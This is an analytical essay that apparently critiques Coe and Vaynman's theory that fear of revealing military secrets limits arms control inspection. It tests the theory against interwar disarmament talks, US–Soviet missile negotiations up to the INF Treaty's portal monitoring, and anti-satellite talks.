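The British Cabinet refused on-the-spot inspection outright in February 1935, although the minister Anthony Eden and the diplomat William Strang had both urged its importance, according to *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*. A French official complained that Britain wanted France to give it a "blank check" on German rearmament while refusing to help test whether inspection could work. Wilson gives no reason for the Cabinet's decision, so the evidence that Britain was protecting its secrets comes mainly from the documents of 1932 and 1933.

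### What France and Germany wanted

Coe and Vaynman conclude that British resistance to inspection "scuttled" the attempts at general disarmament. The history of the Geneva conference supports a weaker conclusion. Germany mainly demanded the same rights to arm as other countries. France had said before the conference that it would reduce its forces only if Britain and the United States made new commitments to its security, and neither was willing to.

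In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed limiting the French and German armies to 200,000 men each, with a permanent commission to supervise disarmament. By the summer France had accepted most of the plan, on the condition that supervision ran for four years before France had to disarm. Germany refused to wait and left the disarmament conference on 14 October.

On 1 October, the American delegation called German consent to the four-year transition the crux of the problem, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. An American official history on ibiblio includes the assessment that Germany wanted "a free hand, or rather time, to go ahead and rearm". If that was right, Germany would probably have left even if Britain had welcomed inspectors.

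Inspection was not the main obstacle in the talks that followed either. Hitler proposed a German army of 300,000 and an air force half the size of France's, with an international commission to supervise both. France broke off negotiations in April 1934, citing Germany's military budget. Hitler may not have meant the offer seriously, but France objected to the scale of German rearmament rather than to any difficulty in checking it.

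Coe and Vaynman could reply that France should still have been able to secure German restraint through concessions. A real French government had much less freedom to make them than the states in their model. Davies judges that the terms of 1933 were the most France could concede, given how much its people feared Nazi Germany. The model leaves out this kind of limit because it treats states as single decision-makers.

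France also knew a good deal about German cheating, even without inspectors. Its intelligence service noticed that Germany's military budget was disproportionately large and that the German army had too many non-commissioned officers, who could train a larger force. It knew that German pilots were training in the Soviet Union and that Germany was secretly acquiring forbidden weapons. French delegates threatened several times to reveal this evidence.

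French intelligence could detect German violations, although it could not tell exactly how quickly Germany could expand its forces. This complicates the claim that governments could not monitor land and air forces from outside. But detecting the violations did not stop Germany from rearming, and better inspection would have achieved little if France and its partners were not prepared to respond to what they already knew.

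### Money and offensive weapons

Saving money was one reason for the naval treaties. The five signatories of the Washington treaty wrote in its preamble that they wanted "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared that an arms race would heavily burden the economy. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would reduce the American fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

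These motives explain why governments wanted to limit ships, but armies and aircraft cost money too. Budget pressure can explain why governments limited ships but not armies or aircraft only if battleships were a much greater burden, or if governments considered them easier to give up. Coe and Vaynman don't compare the costs, so their evidence cannot rule this out. More likely, governments limited ships because they wanted to save money and ships were easy to count.

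Another possibility is that governments limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little evidence of this in conference transcripts or internal British and American discussions. Governments tried to identify offensive weapons but could not agree on a definition, because each described the weapons it relied on most as defensive. Coe and Vaynman add that limits on defensive weapons also save money, so states have a reason to negotiate over both kinds.

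The terms of the Washington treaty support them, since the restrictions on Pacific islands applied to coastal defences. So does the Geneva conference. In June 1932 the American president, Herbert Hoover, proposed abolishing bombers, tanks and heavy guns because they were offensive. Britain opposed a complete ban on tanks or on bombing from the air, and France objected that the plan did nothing for its security. The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons mattered a great deal in the debates, but governments didn't reach an agreement on the weapons they most often called offensive.

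### Cheating on tonnage

Foreign observers could count ships more easily than they could weigh them. In 1932 the Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small violations of the tonnage limits, but it considered these marginal because a large excess would be easy to detect. Some navies did exceed the limits. Italy and Japan, for example, built heavy cruisers that weighed more than the permitted 10,000 tons.

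If the United States had built its full 525,000 tons of capital ships and each had been 10 per cent too heavy, the hidden excess would have totalled 52,500 tons, the weight of one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. But because this weight would have been spread across the fleet, it would have meant better armour or engines on existing ships rather than additional battleships. The treaty also allowed navies to add up to 3,000 tons to each older capital ship for protection against air and submarine attack, so its signatories had already accepted differences of roughly this size.

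The naval treaties limited the building of large warships for more than a decade without perfect monitoring, which is consistent with the theory. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of these limits in the mid-1930s to political changes in Germany and Japan, and do not suggest that battleships had become harder to count.

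## United States and Soviet missiles, 1964 to 1987

In a 1951 estimate on a census of American and Soviet forces, the CIA wrote that the more "frequent, thorough, and unrestricted" the inspections, the less the Soviet Union could hide, "but the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman quote this sentence as evidence that officials saw the transparency–security trade-off from the beginning of the Cold War.

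The published conclusions of the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* recommended limits on inspection. Inspectors would have as much freedom as possible to check the numbers, types and sizes of weapons, but they would not examine technical specifications or performance. The census would leave out manufacturing processes, the details of new weapons and the sensitive parts of research, which the CIA regarded as the measure of American technological superiority. Each country would disclose its least sensitive information first, and both would take each step at the same time.

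The CIA did not expect this to work well. It was convinced that the Soviet Union would join in bad faith. It thought the United States would probably learn more in the early phases, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about America than America knew about it. But the advantage would shift as the census reached more sensitive subjects, and the agency thought keeping Soviet inspectors from learning things too early would be extremely difficult.

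The CIA compared what the two sides would learn, as if American discoveries could make up for Soviet ones, but in Coe and Vaynman's extension of the formal model they cannot. Still, the idea that inspectors could measure a weapon without studying it proved useful under the 1987 missile treaty, when American inspectors at a Soviet factory identified missiles by the size of one section.

### The freeze of 1964

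In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson invited the Soviet Union to explore freezing the "numbers and kinds" of both sides' strategic nuclear vehicles, "whether planes or missiles, whether offensive or defensive". According to an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the idea came out of the agency's failed attempt to win the government's support for a 30 per cent cut in these weapons.

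The two countries had been arguing about inspection for years. In talks on general disarmament, the Soviet Union had offered to let inspectors visit declared factories and watch the destruction of weapons, but not search for hidden factories or stocks. In 1963 the two sides failed to agree on a ban on underground nuclear tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

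American agencies disagreed about how much inspection a freeze would need. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on American intelligence. Partly because of this, the United States never specified how many inspections it wanted. According to the State Department's *Summary of Actions*, in June 1964 the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who settled arms control policy, had still not decided how to control launchers or whether inspectors making spot checks would need aerial surveillance. They also discussed the risk that verification would compromise American intelligence sources, presumably because choosing where to inspect could reveal what the United States already knew.

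At the same meeting, General Maxwell Taylor presented the views of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The committee then narrowed what inspectors would look at by deciding not to control guidance systems or re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The summary does not include a reason. But Coe and Vaynman report an American warning from that year that inspectors of re-entry vehicles could learn secrets about the warheads inside and the devices that helped them get past missile defences. They also cite a senior official who recalled that the Americans found mutual inspection of missile stocks no more acceptable than the Russians did.

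In August 1964, American diplomats presented a plan in Geneva that did not ask inspectors to verify existing stocks, but Soviet diplomats still considered the inspections it did require excessive. The Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that something might be possible if the United States dropped its demand for inspection, but he made no counterproposal.

American analysts thought the Soviet objection to inspection was mainly military. They wrote in a top secret 1963 paper, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, that access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so help the United States destroy Soviet weapons before the Soviets could use them. They also thought Soviet leaders disliked having any authority on Soviet territory that they did not control. In March 1964 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, described traditional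 Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament" (source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*). He was talking about closed nuclear plants, but the principle would also have ruled out inspecting a freeze, because a freeze left every existing weapon in place.

The Soviet response to another American proposal is more direct evidence of a concern with secrecy. Alongside the freeze, the United States proposed that both countries stop making fissile material for weapons. The Soviets refused, saying this might reveal the size of their stockpile and endanger their security.

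But the freeze would also have preserved a large American lead. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), American intelligence agencies suggested that the Soviets might combine "numerically inferior" intercontinental forces with missile defences, possibly their largest new military programme. Because Johnson's proposal also covered defensive weapons, it could have kept the Soviet Union behind while restricting the missile defences that might have compensated. The disarmament agency's own history lists the Soviet refusal to accept American superiority as one reason the proposal failed. Coe and Vaynman mention this reason only in a footnote.

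The two reasons are hard to separate, because having fewer missiles also made inspection more dangerous. If a country reveals where fifty of its missiles are, an enemy that destroys them removes a twentieth of a force of a thousand but half of a force of a hundred. Even if inspections had been harmless, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to accept a freeze unless the United States offered something in return. Tsarapkin's hint is some evidence that the Soviet Union might have accepted one, but he never said on what terms.

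### Counting silos instead of missiles

In May 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It limited the launchers of long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, without any on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman regard it as very similar to the failed freeze and argue that it succeeded because of satellites. Their appendix misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, which puts fifteen years between the two negotiations instead of eight. The shorter interval leaves less time for satellites to have transformed the problem.

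The reasoning about satellites is still plausible. A missile silo is large and fixed, so a satellite can photograph it repeatedly during construction. The missile itself is hidden, first in a factory and then underground. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines, which satellites could reliably observe, and the United States dropped its demand for inspectors. In terms of the model, monitoring without Soviet consent had become good enough to deter cheating on this limit.

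Like the naval treaties, SALT I was almost a pure closed deal, but each side did promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. These promises helped each country observe the other without letting foreigners into any base or factory. However, SALT I limited only what satellites could see. A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries, and both countries went on adding warheads to the missiles in their permitted launchers.

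Satellites alone cannot explain the change, because the United States already had them in 1964. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1963 that each side could photograph the other from space, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes American intelligence on Soviet strategic weapons at the time as excellent. In a memorandum from January 1964, which the State Department has published, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested that for some agreements "our own means of surveillance may be satisfactory". He was referring to cuts in strategic weapons and a ban on deploying missile defences, and did not say the same of a freeze on producing missiles.

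Bundy's distinction suggests that the choice of what to limit mattered at least as much as the quality of the satellite cameras. Satellites may already have been good enough in 1964 to check some limits on deployed weapons, but their images could not show what a factory was making. SALT I was easier to monitor partly because its limits could be checked with less capable satellites.

Vaynman and another co-author have since argued that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear forces. American analysts could find a launch site without knowing which programme it served, and the freeze proposal would have sent inspectors to both kinds of site. By the end of the decade the Soviets were putting military missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets grew larger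 and still flew from well-known sites surrounded by a lot of equipment. American intelligence could tell the two programmes apart by 1971, and its analysts attributed this to differences in the rockets and sites rather than to better satellites.

Both explanations fit the trade-off theory, since recognisable missiles and better cameras each make cheating easier to detect without inspectors. If better cameras were decisive, limits on later missiles should have been even easier to monitor. Instead, monitoring became difficult again in the 1980s, as the silo explanation predicts, because American satellites could not reliably follow missiles on mobile launchers. This suggests that the Soviets' use of silos was a large part of what made SALT I possible.

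By 1972 the Soviet Union had also built up its forces to rough parity, so limits no longer meant accepting a clear American lead. According to the State Department account of the Johnson years, Khrushchev's fall in 1964 and the escalation of the Vietnam War damaged relations, which then nearly stalled for about two years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts too, and reminded the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, of the "many complexities" in making any freeze acceptable for national security. Because so much changed in eight years, comparing the freeze proposal with SALT I cannot establish that monitoring was decisive. The comparison does support the narrower claim that the superpowers could agree without inspectors once they limited something each could count from outside.

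### Missiles that satellites could not follow

The next negotiation was about land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could threaten the Soviet leadership in Moscow. Both would arrive within minutes, so each side had reason to fear it would have no time to respond, and to consider firing first in a crisis. The missiles were also expensive, so an agreement to remove them would have saved money as well as made war less likely.

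These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, unlike missiles in silos. In 1987 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained that satellites had been good enough for counting silos, but that mobile launchers could move frequently and at night and were "far more easily concealed". Each side would need inspectors on the other's territory to confirm that its rival had destroyed its existing missiles and was making no more.

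In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspection, with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it feared the Americans would use inspections to discover the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". Coe and Vaynman conclude that this fear prevented an agreement in this round.

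The two sides disagreed about more than inspection. They had not settled how many missiles either could keep. The Americans wanted neither side to have any, when only the Soviets had deployed theirs. The Soviets wanted the count to include British and French nuclear forces. The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. Safe and reliable inspection would not have resolved these disputes, but the two sides could not have reached a treaty banning mobile missiles without it.

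The American proposal may not have been entirely serious either. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that the United States sometimes asked for inspections it would not have considered safe at home, expecting the Soviets to refuse and leave it with the "moral high ground". As long as the Soviets refused, the United States did not have to decide which of its factories Soviet inspectors could enter.

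### The American retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

Once the Soviet Union became interested in inspection, American officials had to take their own proposal seriously. Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar or military suppliers' industrial processes. In 1987 even some experts who normally supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities".

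Officials nicknamed unlimited inspection the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets demand entry to the factory that made the breakfast cereal. If any building could conceal a missile, a right to search for missiles meant a right to enter any building. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection altogether. William Burns, then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in 1988 that "anywhere, anytime" inspection would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

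The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, described the problem in his memoir as a "very expensive trade off". The more certain the United States wanted to be about Soviet behaviour, the more of its own secrets it would have to expose, because the same rules would apply to both countries. He feared that the talks could fail because any inspections strict enough to catch Soviet cheating would also compromise American defences. Coe and Vaynman's model rules out an agreement under almost exactly this condition.

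### A scanner at the factory gate

The most difficult site to inspect was a Soviet factory that had produced the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and would go on producing the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage, and each left the factory in a closed canister, so an inspector could not be sure from the outside which missile it held. Opening the canister would have settled the question, but it would also have shown the Americans the details of a weapon that was staying in service.

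The Defense Department had begun looking for a solution soon after the first round broke down. Late in 1983 it asked Sandia National Laboratory, a weapons lab, how inspectors could monitor the exit of a missile factory. Sandia began work on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale site to test them. The Americans then proposed stationing inspectors at the gate of one factory on each side instead of letting them roam through many.

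When a canister reached the gate, the inspectors would use an X-ray device, later known as CargoScan, to measure the missile's second stage through the canister wall. The dimensions of that stage were the one difference that mattered between the SS-20 and the SS-25. If they matched those of an SS-25, the missile could leave without anyone opening the canister.

In the model's terms, the scanner raised the chance of detecting a banned missile without giving the inspecting side much military advantage. In the earlier numerical example, such a device would reduce the military advantage the inspecting side gains for each improvement in detection, which could make an open deal possible.

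CargoScan did not lower that rate to zero. During the treaty's implementation, the Soviets accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The extra centimetres could matter because they showed more of a missile still in the Soviet arsenal. Coe and Vaynman write that the scanner would provide no additional information about permitted missiles, but a dispute about the size of the image makes sense only if the image contained something worth protecting. An information barrier would have avoided that dispute, because it measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes-or-no answer instead of a picture like CargoScan's.

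### The inspections in the INF Treaty

On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which also banned some shorter-range missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty provided for five types of inspection.

| Type | Purpose | When or how often |
|---|---|---|
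| Baseline | Check the missiles and launchers each side had declared | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Confirm the destruction of missiles and launchers | During the three years allowed for destruction |
| Closeout | Confirm that a declared site had stopped all banned activity | After each site closed |
| Short-notice | Return to declared sites and former sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five |
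| Portal monitoring | Watch what left one missile factory on each side | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

The short-notice quotas allowed each side 185 inspections over 13 years, far more access than the Soviet Union had ever accepted. This still fell well short of "anytime, anywhere", because inspectors could visit only places on an agreed list and could not inspect missile factories at short notice. The permanent monitors watched the gates of a Soviet plant at Votkinsk and an American plant at Magna, Utah.

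American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations. Inspectors at Votkinsk would not see missiles leaving a secret factory elsewhere. The agreement could survive this weakness because a few hidden missiles were probably not worth the risk of discovery. Both countries would keep thousands of other nuclear warheads, so a small number of illegal SS-20s would have changed little. A complete ban also made violations easier to establish, because a single sighting of a banned missile would be proof, whereas under a limit of, say, 200, inspectors would have had to count them all.

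### Did both sides reassess the risk?

Coe and Vaynman explain the success of the second round by arguing that both sides came to see the trade-off as mild. On the American side, the trade-off became milder because the proposal changed, even as anxiety about Soviet spying had, if anything, increased. American officials discovered that unlimited inspection was more dangerous than they had allowed for, and they asked for narrower inspections.

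The Soviet Union changed more. By late summer 1986 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was openly telling military leaders that American demands for inspection were "harmless enough". In August the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, debated inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Oleg Grinevsky, a security adviser to Gorbachev, argued that inspections would let the Soviet Union learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him.

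Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the military was protecting itself from embarrassment. They cite Shevardnadze's memoir, in which he wrote that opposition to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". In their view, he meant failings that threatened Soviet leaders' careers, not weaknesses the United States could have exploited in a war.

This reading is questionable, because the same weakness can be both. If Soviet divisions in Europe were disorganised, an American general would have wanted to know. British ministers in 1933 feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and Coe and Vaynman treat that fear as a military reason to refuse inspection. Akhromeev had much the same worry. The difference may be that Soviet leaders no longer thought an American attack likely enough for the exposure to matter, but that would be a change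 in their view of the United States, not of inspection. The August debate was also about troops in Europe, not missile factories, so it is only indirect evidence about the INF Treaty.

Several Soviet agencies studied the matter and concluded that the earlier fears had been exaggerated. Coe and Vaynman take this from a history by Aleksandr Savelev and Nikolay Detinov of how the Soviet Union made arms control decisions. The agencies' conclusion is the better evidence for a real reassessment because it suggests that the new view was not just Shevardnadze's opinion. Papers belonging to Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on arms control, also show that before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, officials were preparing proposals to inspect missile factories.

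Soviet negotiators then offered more access than the Americans wanted. Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive verification to Secretary of State George Shultz in April 1987. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans would send inspectors only to the factory gate, whereas his side proposed to let them in. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs. If Vorontsov's was sincere, however, it complicates the account of the scanner, because the Soviets were by then offering to expose the secrets it protected. The final limit on access to factories would then have owed more to American than to Soviet caution.

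The order of events also suggests that something other than the scanner first changed Soviet minds. Sandia was only beginning to work on specific designs in 1986, when the Politburo overruled Akhromeev. American experts later had to explain the technology to their Soviet counterparts, which may well have helped the two sides settle the details, but the political leaders had already decided that they could accept inspectors in principle.

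Their reasons may have gone beyond the military balance. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that inspections could give Gorbachev greater oversight of his own armed forces and arms industry. If so, some of what inspectors revealed would have been useful to him, a possibility the model excludes. The apparent change in the Soviet estimate of the risk may partly have been a new leadership overruling officers whose estimate had not changed.

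Even so, the two governments were still arguing about access in November 1987, less than a month before the signing. They had already agreed which missiles to eliminate. When their most senior officials met that month to settle the remaining issues, most of these concerned verification. According to participants' memoirs, the most contentious was an American wish to keep some U.S. sites closed to Soviet monitors. This is good evidence that inspection was the main remaining obstacle late in the second round, though not necessarily in the first.

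### Political upheaval as an explanation

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman explains the timing of the INF Treaty differently, using her argument about political upheaval. She argues that each government had become less sure that the other would cheat, so a closely monitored agreement was now worth the risk.

Vaynman begins with a meeting in a Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987, where Reagan's advisers brought him a list of unresolved issues in the draft treaty, with verification at the top. The advisers disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow really intended to cooperate. In memoranda from late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers tried to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and the Republican defeat in that year's congressional elections. They judged him to be in a "serious position" at home. Vaynman concludes that the doubts on both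 sides "likely enabled" the treaty.

The evidence is stronger for the American side than for the Soviet side. The memoranda show that Soviet officials were watching American politics, but Vaynman has to infer what they concluded about Reagan's willingness to keep an agreement. The Politburo also overruled Akhromeev in August 1986, before the November elections and the Iran–Contra revelations. Reagan's troubles may have encouraged Soviet leaders to finish the treaty, but they cannot explain why those leaders were already willing to accept inspectors.

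Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 fits the argument better, since it gave American officials a reason to doubt what they had long believed about the Soviet Union. But Gorbachev also made real concessions on inspection, so it is hard to tell whether the Americans signed because they were less certain that the Soviets would cheat or because they were offered terms that Moscow had previously refused. In either case, Vaynman's theory can explain why a wary American government insisted on inspectors. It explains less well why the same government asked for fewer inspections in 1987 than in the first round, when it had been more hostile to Moscow and had much less reason to expect Soviet inspectors at its own factories.

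## Satellites, chemicals and germs: weapons that share sites with industry

The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna watched factories that made missiles. Many other weapons come from sites that also do civilian work. A chemical plant that supplies industry can also make ingredients for a nerve agent, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart. The label "dual-use" therefore cannot explain why states let inspectors into chemical plants but not biological laboratories. They instead use two properties, distinguishability and integration, to predict where the transparency–security trade-off will be worst.

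### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and build it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly the civilian version could become a weapon. A battleship's guns and armour distinguish it from a cargo ship. Chemicals are much harder to tell apart. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, odourless liquids, so an inspector has to take a sample to know which one a tank contains.

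Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. Nuclear technology is powerful but has low integration, because states use it for a few purposes at isolated sites. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Drones have high integration, so an inspector checking a drone factory for one banned model might also learn about other military drones that share its parts, how many drones the country could build in a war, and designs that a commercial competitor would like to copy.

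In the numerical example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a single rate, $a$, measured how much military advantage inspection gave away for each improvement in detection. Vaynman and Volpe's two properties help explain that rate. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when a technology is hard to distinguish, and the same access exposes more when the technology is highly integrated.

Vaynman and Volpe also count trade secrets among the things a state could lose, which stretches the original theory. A stolen manufacturing process rarely tempts the inspecting state to start a conflict. The theft harms the company that owned the process, so it is more like a cost of monitoring than a reason for the inspecting state to break the deal. Vaynman and Volpe reply that industrial espionage can make a rival richer and eventually stronger. That may be true, but this danger develops much more slowly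 than the danger created by showing an enemy where to aim its missiles.

### Twenty-four technologies

To test these ideas, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. For each technology, they wrote a case study, rated both properties as high or low, and looked at which agreements states reached or failed to reach. Five technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

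| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | Best prospects, with few constraints on monitoring | 2: space technology before 1970, long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6: early firearms, biotechnology before 1953, long-range rockets before 1970, chemicals, nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons only |
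| Easy to distinguish, high integration | Modest prospects, with unilateral monitoring or restricted inspection | 16: mostly conventional weapons, such as warships, aircraft and artillery | Agreements in many cases |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | A "dead zone" with few or no agreements | 5: motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, cyber weapons, space technology from 1970, drones from 2006 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

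Vaynman and Volpe treat five of these episodes as neutral. Victors imposed the limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes, so the technology may have had little influence on those limits. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles are neutral because other considerations made limits unattractive.

The framework is best at explaining the form agreements take. For conventional weapons that were easy to distinguish but widely used, states often relied on their own intelligence. When they needed inspectors, they restricted them. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

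Nuclear technology fits well too. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention any risk to the country's other military secrets. They also thought inspection would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. This contradicts Coe and Vaynman's assumption that what inspectors learn never helps the inspected state.

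The test is weaker than 29 episodes might suggest. "Modest prospects" are compatible with both success and failure, so the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the nuclear agreements both count as consistent with the framework. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons without providing for any inspection. Vaynman and Volpe consider it strong support, although they expect intrusive inspections for this type of technology. They reason that states solved the problem by banning only the use of the weapons in battle, which everyone could see. That is plausible, but it is hard to think of an agreement they would have counted as evidence against the framework.

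The predictions at the two extremes are sharper, but they cover only seven episodes. Four of the five technologies in the dead zone had no agreement, and Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall there too. The lack of a treaty is evidence about inspection only if governments wanted a treaty. Partly for this reason, Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies such as electricity and semiconductors. Including them would have favoured the theory, because nobody has limited them and few governments would have wanted to. The same objection could apply to motor vehicles, which they included.

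### The anti-satellite talks

Space technology is a better test, because governments tried to limit it both before and after it changed. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), President Eisenhower had insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations when he first proposed such a ban in 1960. The final treaty had no arrangements for inspecting satellites.

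Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the simplicity of early satellites. Most served a single purpose, and their orbits and radio signals often revealed it. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst wrote that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information. American officials also thought neither side had much reason to cheat, because ballistic missiles were a cheaper and more effective way to deliver warheads.

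Another reason the officials did not demand inspections of Soviet launches was that they worried the Soviets would then ask to inspect launches of American spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe class space technology in this period as low integration. The spy satellites fit that label because they were few and separate from other forces, but they were also extremely secret. Integration measures how much else an inspector might see, so it does not capture how sensitive the inspected object itself is.

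During the 1970s, civilian spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with other objects in orbit. An attacker would need the same abilities, so it became harder to tell whether a satellite was a weapon. Armed forces also began to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and targeting, and companies started to sell satellite services, so inspecting a satellite would reveal more sensitive information.

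The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons from 1968 to 1971 and again from 1976 to 1978. The second series alarmed American officials, and President Carter proposed talks. *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes three rounds, in Helsinki in June 1978, Bern in early 1979 and Vienna from April to June 1979. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to treat the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it was harmless. The Americans also suspected that the Soviets might hide weapons on other satellites.

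The Vienna round ended on 15 June 1979, three days before Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT II missile treaty. The timing supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument, since relations were good enough for a missile treaty when the satellite talks stalled. The comparison isn't perfect, because the missile negotiators had been working for years and the satellite negotiators for only one. Neither side formally withdrew, but the satellite talks never resumed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

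Vaynman and Volpe count 1981–82 as a second failed negotiation, though the United States and the Soviet Union hardly negotiated. The Soviet Union submitted draft treaties to the United Nations in 1981 and 1983, and the United States declined to discuss either. The 1981 draft would have banned weapons stationed in orbit and forbidden members to damage each other's unarmed spacecraft, but it would still have let both sides develop, test and deploy anti-satellite weapons on the ground or on aircraft. The much broader 1983 draft would have required both sides to destroy their existing anti-satellite weapons and banned any military use of crewed spacecraft. The United States was unlikely to accept that ban, because it used the Shuttle to launch spy satellites.

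In a March 1984 report to Congress, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might help, it said, but they could require access to American space systems and create an "unacceptable risk" to the secrets those systems held. They could also harm civilian uses of space. The administration described the trade-off in almost the same terms as Coe and Vaynman's theory.

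Even minor cheating would have been dangerous. In a document the CIA has released, American officials commenting on two congressional resolutions pointed out that the United States and its allies depended on a small number of satellites. Unlike a few hidden SS-20s, a few hidden anti-satellite weapons could have destroyed a large share of their targets.

Reagan's covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984) also gives a reason unrelated to inspection: Soviet reconnaissance and targeting satellites were themselves a threat, and the United States wanted to be able to destroy them. A later White House paper, summarised in Reagan's *Statement by Assistant to the President*, called an American anti-satellite weapon an important deterrent and asked Congress to lift its moratorium on testing one. An administration that wanted this weapon had a motive to emphasise how hard a ban would be to verify, even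 if it sincerely believed that verification would be hard.

The two programmes were also unequal. The Soviets had a working weapon, while the Americans had a potentially better one not yet tested. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a permanent test ban might have locked in American inferiority. In the summer of 1984 the two governments again tried to arrange talks and failed. The Soviets wanted a moratorium on testing, and the Americans wanted to discuss nuclear missiles as well. When negotiations on space and nuclear weapons did begin in 1985, the Soviets insisted that Reagan first give up his plans for missile defence. In the last round, from 1987 to 1989, American officials still thought a ban would need on-site inspection and were still unwilling to accept the risks. The trade-off was an obstacle throughout, but the record doesn't show that removing it would have produced a treaty.

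The difficulty was sometimes deciding which military systems a treaty should cover, rather than telling civilian technology from military. Participants in a 1984 workshop recorded in *Arms Control in Space* discussed "residual" capability, the power of systems built for other purposes to destroy satellites. One possible example was Galosh, a Soviet interceptor designed to shoot down missiles. Everyone already knew Galosh was military, and inspectors could not have settled whether a ban on anti-satellite weapons should cover it.

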